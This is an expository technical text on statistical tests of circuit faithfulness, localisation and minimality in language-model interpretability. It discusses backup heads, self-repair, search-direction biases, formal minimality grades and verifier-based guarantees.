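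When researchers fix the threshold a circuit must meet, its size depends on the task and model. At a threshold of 85%, the animacy circuit needs 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the three other models. Rai and colleagues instead fixed the size at 5% of the edges. In Llama 3.1 8B, their circuit for addition scored 0.92, and their circuit for remembering which object is in which box scored 0.60. The second circuit would need more edges to meet the usual threshold.

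The 80% and 85% figures don't come from a theory of how closely a circuit must match the model to be a good explanation. "At least 80%" also sets no upper limit, so a circuit with three times the model's logit difference would qualify. Rai and colleagues show that a circuit combining two unrelated mechanisms can also score highly.

### The equivalence test

Shi and colleagues replace the threshold with a statistical test. For each example they calculate $\Delta = s(C(x), y) - s(M(x), y)$, the circuit's score minus the model's. Their null hypothesis, that either is about equally likely to come out ahead, then becomes

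$$H_0:\quad \left|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1.$$

The tolerated range is 40% to 60%. The test statistic is the distance between the observed proportion of wins and 50%. If this distance is large, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the circuit fails.

All four circuits from trained models failed:

| Circuit | Proportion of examples on which it outscored the model |
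|---|---|
| Induction | 0.03 |
| Greater-than | 0.07 |
| Docstring | 0.10 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.24 |

These proportions are far from 0.4. For induction, a proportion of 0.03 is consistent with one win in the 40 passages of web text. If each passage counts as one example, the p-value against a true proportion of 0.4 is about 0.00000004. The circuits fall below the model too consistently for chance to explain.

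Shi and colleagues write that all the circuits except the one for indirect objects are "much worse than the original model at the task". The proportions don't support that, because they don't measure the size of the gap. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every example never beats it, and so fails as badly as one that can't do the task at all. Such small, consistent gaps are quite plausible. If hundreds of edges outside the circuit each help a tiny bit, ablating them will lower the score slightly on almost every example.

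A circuit can also pass this test when its scores are far from the model's. The circuit in the table at the start of this section scores higher than the model on two sentences and lower on the other two. If that pattern continued over thousands of sentences, the circuit would pass, even though its score usually differs from the model's by more than half the model's average score. Counting how often the circuit scores higher lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as averaging does.

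Another flaw is that an exact copy of the model would fail the test with seven or more examples. The copy's $\Delta$ is always zero, so it never outscores the model, and the formula counts this as zero wins. The same problem affects the two compiled circuits, whose performance is identical to the model's by design. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the sign test can't be applied to these circuits and leave their proportions blank, yet their main table lists both as passing. The compiled circuits therefore don't validate the equivalence test, because their verdict comes from how they were built. Counting a tie as half a win would fix this particular flaw.

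### Passing for lack of data

Five sentences are too few to fail even a circuit that loses every time, and ten are not much better. Take a circuit that wins on 2 of 10 examples. The proportion is 0.3 away from one half, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least that far away, which means 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 wins. Shi and colleagues calculate it for a true chance of winning of 0.6, at the edge of the tolerated range:

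$$p = \sum_{k \in \{0,1,2,8,9,10\}} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{10-k} \approx 0.18.$$

The p-value is well above 0.05, so the circuit passes even though it loses four times out of five. With 10 examples, a circuit fails only if it wins 0, 1, 9 or 10 times.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real departure from the null. Suppose a circuit's true chance of outscoring the model is 0.24, the proportion for the indirect-object circuit. With 10 examples, the test's power would be only 27%, so the circuit would pass 73% of the time. With 100 examples, where a circuit fails if it wins on 31 or fewer, the power would be about 96%.

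A circuit is more likely to pass when the test uses too little data, so low statistical power can't explain why the four circuits failed. For the same reason, a researcher could help a circuit pass by testing it on fewer sentences.

### Making equivalence the thing to prove

Statisticians normally avoid this problem by exchanging the hypotheses. The null becomes that the circuit and the model *differ* by at least some margin $\delta$, and the researcher needs enough data to reject it. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. If $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta$ over the whole task, the researcher has to reject both

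$$H_{01}:\ \mu \le -\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{02}:\ \mu \ge \delta.$$

Rejecting $H_{01}$ rules out a circuit that is too weak, and rejecting $H_{02}$ rules out one that is too strong. Rejecting both at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for $\mu$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. With little data the interval is wide, so the circuit can't pass.

Suppose we keep Shi and colleagues' win proportions and tolerance, but now require evidence that the circuit's chance of winning is above 0.4 and below 0.6. Ten examples are never enough, because even an exact split of 5 wins in 10 gives a p-value of 0.37. A circuit that wins on exactly half the examples needs nearly 80 of them to pass. A circuit whose true chance of winning is one half needs about 210 examples to have an 80% chance of passing.

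It makes more sense to apply the procedure to the scores themselves, because then the size of the gap counts. An exact copy passes easily, and so does a circuit that is only very slightly worse. With a margin of 10% of the model's score, or 0.36, the indirect-object circuit can't pass, because its average gap is 0.46. With a margin of 20%, or 0.71, about 170 sentences are enough for it to pass if the gap varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 2. The common 80% threshold is similar to the 20% margin, but it has no upper limit and doesn't allow for sampling error.

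Even this version tests an average, so the circuit in the table could still pass it. A stricter test counts the examples on which the gap is smaller than $\delta$ in either direction. The null hypothesis is that the gap is this small on at most 90% of the task. If a circuit stays within the margin on all of 29 randomly chosen examples, we can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, since $0.9^{29}$ is about 0.047. The circuit in the table would fail this test for any margin up to 1.4.

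None of this determines what $\delta$ should be. A gap of 20% might be acceptable for learning roughly where GPT-2 small handles names, but predicting its rare mistakes would require a much smaller one. The researcher has to choose $\delta$ before seeing the circuit's scores, because otherwise they could always make it large enough for the circuit to pass.

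## Whether removing the circuit removes the ability

A circuit can match the model within any margin we choose even if the model doesn't depend on it. Running the circuit alone shows that its edges are sufficient for the task, but they aren't necessary if the model can reach the answer another way, as in the earlier example with two separate paths.

### Removing the same parts from both

Wang and colleagues tried to catch this problem with a criterion called completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then damaging the circuit and the model in the same way should have the same effect on both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's components, the incompleteness score

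$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $\setminus K$ means that we ablate the components in $K$. If $K$ is empty, this is the ordinary faithfulness gap. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the score compares the complement with a model that has no working heads at all, which amounts to a test of localisation. Completeness therefore includes both properties and adds all the cases in between.

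The indirect-object circuit has too many subsets to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample, as they did for minimality. The sample included ten random subsets, each class of heads as a whole, and ten subsets built one component at a time to make the score as large as possible. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, but the subsets built to maximize the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

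Judging a circuit by its worst result across so many cases is a harsh standard, and the naive circuit, which omits the backup heads, did about as badly as the full one. Removing whole classes of heads was more informative, because it showed that the naive circuit was incomplete but did not show this for the full circuit.

### The independence test

Shi and colleagues avoid the search over subsets. They reason that if the circuit does all the work, the complement's score on a sentence should carry no information about the model's score on that sentence. Their null hypothesis is

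$$H_0:\quad s(\bar{C}(X), Y) \;\perp\; s(M(X), Y),$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the complement and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". The circuit passes if the data fail to reject this.

The test starts by scoring the model and the complement on every example. It then measures how strongly the two lists of scores depend on each other, using the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For each pair of examples $i$ and $j$, we calculate how similar the model's two scores are, on a scale that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart, and call this $K_{ij}$. We do the same for the complement and call the result $L_{ij}$. The usual estimate is

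$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij},$$

where the tildes mean that we have centred each table of similarities so that its rows and columns average zero. HSIC is high when examples that look alike to the model also look alike to the complement. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects curved relationships, such as a complement that does best where the model's score is middling.

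An HSIC value means little by itself, so the test compares it with values produced by chance. It shuffles the model's scores, which pairs each complement score with the model's score on another example, and recalculates HSIC. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a higher HSIC than the true pairing. If 10 out of 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.01.

| Circuit | HSIC | p-value | Verdict |
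|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R and Tracr-P (compiled) | 0.000 | 1.000 | pass |
| Induction | 0.001 | 0.669 | pass |
| Indirect object identification | 0.001 | 0.01 | fail |
| Docstring | 0.001 | 0.01 | fail |
| Greater-than | 0.000 | 0.000 | fail |

The induction circuit has the same HSIC as two circuits that fail the test, and the greater-than circuit has a lower HSIC but fails most clearly. HSIC depends on the spread of the scores and on how quickly similarity falls off with distance, so we can't use it to rank the complements by how much ability they keep.

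The induction test also used only 40 passages of text. If each passage counts as one example, even an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time, so the pass is weak evidence that the complement retains nothing. A large sample creates the opposite problem because the null hypothesis, unlike the one for equivalence, has no tolerance. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.03 would usually be enough to fail a circuit, although it would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in the scores.

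The compiled circuits probably pass only because their score never varies. The score is the distance from the correct output, which is always zero for a compiled model that always gets the right answer. A constant is independent of everything, so any subgraph would pass, even one that has nothing to do with the task. If the scores varied independently, the p-values would be scattered between 0 and 1, but both compiled circuits have a p-value of exactly 1.000. (The algorithm as printed counts only shuffles with a strictly higher HSIC, which would give a p-value of 0 for a constant, so the code presumably counts ties.) As with the equivalence test, the compiled models don't provide much of a check.

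### Independence is not the same as lost ability

Suppose a model has the logit differences below on four sentences, and consider two possible complements.

| Sentence | Model | Complement A | Complement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |

Complement A still picks the right name every time, by a comfortable margin. Because its scores are constant, they are independent of the model's, so the circuit passes the test even though removing it did not remove the ability. Complement B scores the two names almost equally, but the tiny differences follow the model's scores perfectly, so the circuit fails the test given enough sentences like these.

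Dependence can also arise because some examples are harder than others. In the greater-than task, a start year ending in 90 leaves only nine valid answers, while one ending in 10 leaves 89. Suppose we knock out every edge in the model, so that it gives the same output as for the sentence with 01, and that this output spreads a probability of 0.8 evenly over the numbers from 02 to 99. The score is +0.65 when the true start year ends in 10 and −0.65 when it ends in 90. The score depends heavily on the start year because the scoring rule uses it, even though no information about that year has reached the output.

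The model's score is also likely to vary with the start year, because late years leave so few valid answers. If it does, the two sets of scores are dependent, and the greater-than circuit would fail the independence test even if its complement had no ability. We can't tell from the published p-value how much of the dependence comes from this effect.

A researcher could build a more direct test from Wang and colleagues' criterion with $K = C$. On each sentence, the researcher would subtract the fully ablated model's score from the complement's score. Because the sentence's difficulty affects both scores, a complement with no ability gets a difference near zero however late the start year is. Complement A would get a large difference and fail. The researcher could then use two one-sided tests, as for preservation, to show that the average difference lies within a margin $\delta$ chosen in advance.

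### Backup heads

Localisation can also fail because the model has other ways to do the task. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that affected the output directly after the knockout and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers even before the knockout. The other four vary. Two of them, for instance, attend equally to both names and copy both.

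*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports newer measurements of the same heads. On its sentences, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each separately. A circuit without the backups had an incompleteness of 0.47 when the name movers were removed from both the circuit and the model. Adding the eight heads that the paper's method ranked highest reduced this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

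The method also worked beyond GPT-2 small, though less well. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected made circuits more complete than adding random heads did. But across twelve test cases with different kinds of head, the average rank correlation between the method's scores and directly measured repair was only 0.12.

The published indirect-object circuit already includes the eight backup heads, so they can't be the reason it failed the independence test. Either parts of the model outside the circuit can also do some of the task, or the dependence comes from sentences that are harder both for the full model and for the model with the circuit removed.

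### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues gave the name "Hydra effect" to a more general version of this behaviour, in which later layers compensate when researchers ablate an entire earlier layer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) includes a toy model that shows why such results are hard to interpret. A component normally outputs $x = u$, and the final result is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the response of a later component. We ablate the first component by setting $x = 0$ and find that $y$ doesn't change. That could happen in two ways:

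- Erasure: $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels the earlier one. If $u = 3$, then $y$ is 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it.
- Self-repair: $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, but $f = u$ otherwise. Now $y$ is 3 + 0 = 3 before the ablation and 0 + 3 = 3 after it.

Ablating the component alone can't distinguish erasure, where the component never influenced the result, from self-repair, where it produced the whole result but had a substitute.

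Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads across ordinary training text instead of one task. They define a head's direct effect as what its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later components. Self-repair is then the part of the expected loss that fails to appear:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

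If ablating a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but the logit drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3 of the loss, and this amount is the self-repair. Self-repair occurred in several model families, mostly among heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction.

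Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

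Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets 0.19 of the expected drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair. But when we ablate an entire circuit, rescaling can only amplify a preference for the right answer that the complement already has.

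They also traced part of the effect to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output but stop when the head is removed.

### Backups or released counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancelling explains self-repair in general. On their account, some components oppose a signal all the time rather than reacting to damage, and ablating the signal merely removes what they were opposing.

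They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ at each strength, and found that it roughly follows a straight line:

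$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later components the team tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, meaning their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. The team calls these 52 components counterweights.

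How much this matters for localisation depends on $\mathrm{own}_r$. Suppose the core contributes $5\lambda$ and a counterweight contributes $-\lambda$, so $\mathrm{own}_r$ is zero. The intact model scores 4. Removing the core should lower the score by 5, to −1, but the score only falls to 0. This looks like a self-repair of 1, yet the ability is gone and localisation holds. Now suppose the later component contributes $3 - \lambda$ instead. The model scores 7 intact and 3 without the core. The apparent repair is again 1, but much of the ability survives, because the component gets information about the answer by another route. We therefore can't tell from a measurement of self-repair whether localisation has failed.

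The backup name movers seem to resemble the component that contributes $3 - \lambda$. They already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that their response grows gradually as more name movers are ablated. In the indirect-object circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test follow a straight line with a negative slope. This supports their claim that the backups do not switch on suddenly. But the model keeps most of its logit difference without the name movers, so another part of it must still supply the right name.

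The general claim by Ahmad and colleagues needs more testing, because most of their evidence comes from one type of question with a one-word answer. Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they examined to rescaling, far below the earlier figure of 30%, which suggests that the mix of causes differs between settings.

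Self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment that tracked one name-mover head while a model was fine-tuned on the indirect-object task. The model's ability to compensate for losing that head grew steadily, then shifted abruptly. A circuit that passes a localisation test may therefore need retesting after fine-tuning.

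### Why searches leave out the backups

Many circuits lack localisation because of how researchers search for them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyses this using AND gates, which need both inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. A search can test an input by noising, which starts from the normal sentence and corrupts one input, or by denoising, which starts from the corrupted sentence and restores one.

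| Gate | Normal sentence | One input corrupted | Corrupted sentence | One input restored | Direction that misses the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | denoising |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | noising |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | neither |

Most search methods use noising. A method that removes edges one at a time will discard whichever input of an OR gate it tests first, because removing one input has no effect, and keep the other, because removing both does. A method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients may keep neither input.

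Preservation and localisation also need different edges. To preserve the behaviour, the smallest circuit needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. To destroy the behaviour when removed, a circuit needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. Both need all the ADDER inputs. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to drop OR-gate inputs that localisation requires.

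A shared later edge would solve this, as in the earlier example where two heads feed the same MLP. But the name movers and their backups share no such edge because they all write directly to the output.

To address this, the study searches in both directions and combines the results. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, it compared these combined circuits with noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more, especially when the search used gradients, and on their own they were about as faithful as the noising-only circuits. In the indirect-object circuit, the inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as expected of backups. The gates are only an approximation, however. The method labels an edge by whether one or both searches find it, so it mislabels ADDER inputs as AND or OR if one search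 returns many more edges than the other.

The search method also affects how we should interpret negative results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* found no compact replacement in any of its four models after deleting the animacy circuit, but it ranked the remaining edges with a gradient method. If two of the remaining paths could substitute for each other, that ranking might have missed both. Repeating the search in both directions would give stronger evidence that no backup exists.

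## Whether every part of the circuit is needed

The safest way to avoid missing a backup is to include more of the model in the circuit. Minimality limits this, because an ideal circuit has no spare parts. But "no spare parts" can mean several things, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. All of them assume a yes-or-no check for whether a circuit is faithful, such as whether its score stays within some margin of the model's. From weakest to strongest, a faithful circuit is:

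- quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful
- locally minimal if removing any single part makes it unfaithful
- subset-minimal if removing any group of parts makes it unfaithful
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the model has fewer parts.

### One function, several minimal circuits

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a tiny model that uses the operation XOR, written ⊕. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, so any bit XORed with itself gives 0. The model takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and XORs the outputs of six components:

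$$\underbrace{x_2}_{v_1} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_2} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_3} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_4} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_5} \oplus \underbrace{(x_2 \oplus x_2)}_{v_6} = x_2 .$$

The components $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The model therefore outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input when each missing component is set to 0.

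| Circuit | Quasi | Local | Subset | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six components | yes | no | no | no |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $v_2, v_4$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $v_1$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The whole model isn't locally minimal, because removing $v_6$ doesn't change the output. The circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is locally minimal, since removing any one of them changes the output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together doesn't. The circuit of $v_2$ and $v_4$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and it needs both parts to do so. It is still twice as big as necessary, because $v_1$ alone gives the same output.

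(Hadad and colleagues use the five-component circuit as their example of one that is only quasi-minimal. This is a slip, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The whole model is a correct example.)

A circuit with five components can thus pass every single-part test even when one component would be enough. Something similar could happen in a language model if one head raises the score of the right name and another lowers it by the same amount, since removing either head alone changes the score but removing both doesn't.

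### What a greedy search reaches

A greedy search deletes components of the model one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit stays faithful. One pass through $n$ components takes $n$ checks. A component that was necessary early in the pass may become removable after later deletions, so Hadad and colleagues can guarantee only that the search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit.

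A binary search needs far fewer checks. It puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the circuit is still faithful, the search removes more of the list, and otherwise it puts some back. Each step halves the part of the list that is still uncertain. The search stops when removing one more component would break the circuit, which makes the result quasi-minimal.

| Search | Checks for $n$ components | Checks for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges | Guarantee |
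|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 15 | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | $n$ | 32,491 | goes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes | at most $n(n+1)/2$ | about 528 million | locally minimal |

In the XOR model, the greedy search removes $v_6$ and then stops at five components, whatever order it uses. Binary search has a weaker guarantee but can do better. If it starts from $v_6$ and works downwards, it removes three components at once and ends with $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, though it ends with all six if it starts from $v_1$. The grade guarantees only the worst case, and a search may do better by luck.

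### When adding parts can't hurt

The greedy search fails here because the circuit containing only $v_1$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness check monotonic if adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. They prove that with a monotonic check, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit.

To prove this, suppose the search returns a circuit $C$, but some smaller circuit $C'$ inside it is also faithful. Some component is then in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tried removing that component, the remaining circuit contained $C'$, so by monotonicity it was faithful. The search would then have removed the component, which contradicts its being in $C$.

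Language models probably don't satisfy this condition under the usual checks, because adding an attention head that helps with the task without the heads that counteract it can make a circuit score higher than the full model.

Even with a monotonic check, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. To look for the smallest one, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit in the rest of the model. Every faithful circuit includes at least one member of each blocking set. If the check is monotonic, the smallest group with a member in every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit.

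In the earlier example, A and B are separate paths with three edges each, and either can do the greater-than task alone. To block the task, we have to cut at least one edge in each path, which gives nine blocking pairs. The smallest set of edges that includes a member of every pair is one complete path, with three edges. No single edge blocks the task, so a search that considered only single edges would find nothing.

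Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets of up to three components. A faithful circuit must include at least one component from every blocking set, so it must be at least as large as the smallest group that does so for the sets found. In some of their runs, the greedy search returned a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no faithful circuit is smaller.

### Guarantees beyond a sample

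Most faithfulness checks use a sample of inputs, so a circuit might fail on an input just outside the sample. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a continuous range. They join the model to a copy of the circuit and ask the verifier to prove that, for every input $z$ in a range $\mathcal{Z}$,

$$\left\| C(z) - M(z) \right\| \le \delta .$$

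They do the same for ablation, proving that the circuit stays within $\delta$ of the model for a range of values in the complement. Combining the two guarantees can make the check monotonic. If a circuit is faithful for every permitted value of the complement, moving a component into the circuit gives that component a value the proof already covered.

This argument requires the permitted values to include every mixture of signals from two different inputs, which may not be true of real networks. In the XOR model, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are always equal, so taking $v_2$ from an input where $x_1$ is 1 and $v_3$ from an input where $x_1$ is 0 gives a combination that no input produces.

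So far the guarantees cover only small vision models, which recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs or process images from a taxiing aircraft. Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits checked on samples, using a range of small variations around the original images. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits held for every variation in the range, depending on the dataset, compared with 100% of the verified ones. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 for the everyday objects, for example. But finding each verified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for a sampled one.

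The main obstacle to using this on language models is the amount of computation the proofs require. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models and that transformers remain a major challenge. It is also less clear what range of inputs a guarantee should cover for text than for images, because an image's brightness can be changed continuously, but the words in a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973" can't.

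### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Even with faster verifiers, confirming that a circuit is the smallest would mean ruling out every smaller one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the model. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse such problems mathematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Hadad and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that finding explanations with formal guarantees is often intractable, which means roughly that no known method remains practical as the model grows. The quasi-minimal grade, also from Adolfi and colleagues, is a more modest goal, and their binary search reaches it in few checks.

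In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved a parallel result for explanations made of input features instead of parts of the network. They showed that finding the smallest set of features that fixes a multi-layer perceptron's answer, whatever the other features are, is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed answer means considering every setting of the remaining features.

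These results concern the worst case, so finding the smallest circuit for a particular task may still be feasible. But when a published circuit is called "minimal", this usually means only that a search couldn't easily shrink it.

### A looser criterion

Wang and colleagues' criterion, which counts a component as needed if it matters once some others are gone, doesn't fit into this scale. Formally, each component $v$ of a circuit $C$ needs a set $K$ of other components for which

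$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F\big(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})\big) \right|$$

is large, where $F$ is the average logit difference. If $K$ must be empty, we are back to removing one component at a time, as in local minimality. Allowing other sets makes the criterion easier to pass.

The circuit made of both greater-than paths passes Wang and colleagues' criterion, yet it isn't even quasi-minimal, since removing any single edge changes nothing. The full XOR model is quasi-minimal but fails the criterion because $v_6$ never matters.

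The criterion is not very useful for finding unneeded components, because a component needs only one favourable $K$ to pass and researchers can choose from millions. Shi and colleagues also object that it sets no minimum size for the difference. A change of 0.02 in the logit difference might be meaningful, or it might be what any random edge would cause.

### Comparing an edge with random ones

To provide that reference point, Shi and colleagues measure how much an edge matters and compare it with edges that should be useless. They define the effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ as

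$$\delta(e, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| s(C(x_i), y_i) - s(C_{-e}(x_i), y_i) \right|,$$

where $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without that edge. Because of the absolute value, an edge that makes the circuit worse at the task also counts as needed.

The test then works as follows:

1. Calculate $\delta$ for an edge $e^*$ of the candidate circuit $C^*$.
2. Add a random path from the input to the output that contains at least one new edge. The result is an "inflated" circuit, $C^I$.
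3. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it from the inflated circuit, and calculate its $\delta$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, starting from the original circuit each time, and count how often $e^*$ has the larger effect.

The null hypothesis is that $e^*$ beats more than 90% of such random edges:

$$H_0:\quad P\big(\delta(e^*, C^*) > \delta(e^I, C^I)\big) > 0.9 .$$

If $e^*$ beats clearly fewer than 90%, the test rejects the null hypothesis and labels the edge unnecessary. The circuit fails if any edge is unnecessary.

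This tests local minimality at most, because it removes one edge at a time. If we use the inert $v_6$ in place of the random edges, the five-component XOR circuit would pass. The edges that the test labels unnecessary also can't always be removed together, as the circuit with two greater-than paths shows.

### Are the added paths useless?

The comparison assumes that the random path contributes nothing. This is true for the two compiled circuits because the compiler put the whole computation in the known circuit. Both circuits pass, with every edge distinguishable from the random ones. The compiled models check this test better than they check the other two, but they only show that it works when its assumption holds.

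In a trained model, a random path may run through a useful component that the candidate circuit omits. Suppose an edge in the circuit has an effect of 0.02. Of the random edges, 85% have an effect of 0.001, while 15% carry information from an omitted head and have an effect of 0.05. The circuit's edge has a larger effect than only 85% of the random edges, so the test labels it unnecessary, even though its effect is 20 times that of a typical random edge. If the omitted head did nothing, the same edge would have a larger effect than all of them. The test result for an edge can therefore depend on which other components the circuit omits.

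This problem comes from components that add their own share to the result, not from pure backups. If the circuit is path A and the random path is a pure backup, B, removing an edge from B has no effect while A is intact, so B looks useless, as the test assumes. The complements of the two GPT-2 small circuits may well contain such contributing components, since neither circuit passed the independence test. Varying difficulty among the sentences could also explain those failures.

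The reverse problem arises when almost all random edges have an effect close to zero. An edge in the circuit can then have a larger effect than 90% of them even if its own effect is tiny. The test has no minimum effect size, so a pass shows only that every edge in the circuit has a larger effect than most random edges. That effect may still be too small to matter for explaining the task.

Shi and colleagues also suggest that the effects of random edges could set the threshold in the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, though this would rely on the same assumption. The threshold determines how much an edge must matter to stay in the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues tried a range of values for it.

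### Correcting for many edges

Testing every edge at the 5% level creates false alarms. In a circuit with 1,000 edges that only just satisfy the null hypothesis, about 50 would look unnecessary by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of edges tested. With 1,000 edges, an edge is judged unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.00005.

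The price is that truly redundant edges are harder to detect in a large circuit. We can calculate the largest share of random edges that an edge may beat and still be labelled unnecessary:

| Random edges drawn | Circuit with 1 edge tested | Circuit with 1,000 edges tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

An edge whose true effect is larger than that of 80% of random edges ought to fail the test. With 100 random edges, the test would detect such an edge 87% of the time if it were the only one tested, but only 19% of the time if it were one of 1,000. With 10,000 random edges, the test would almost certainly detect it either way. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 for GPT-2 small, so the correction made little difference there, but it would matter much more to a researcher who used far fewer random edges.

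The test is also harder for large circuits to pass, because a single unnecessary edge makes the whole circuit fail. A circuit with 1,000 edges fails if just 0.1% of them are unnecessary, while one with ten edges fails only if at least 10% are. Since a nearly minimal circuit and one with many unnecessary edges both fail, counting the edges that could be removed is more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

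### How much could go

Of the trained circuits, the induction circuit passed the minimality test, while the greater-than and indirect-object circuits failed. Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest individual effects, and measured faithfulness as they went. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit without changing faithfulness, even though Conmy and colleagues had already simplified that circuit. They could remove about 20% in the indirect-object circuit.

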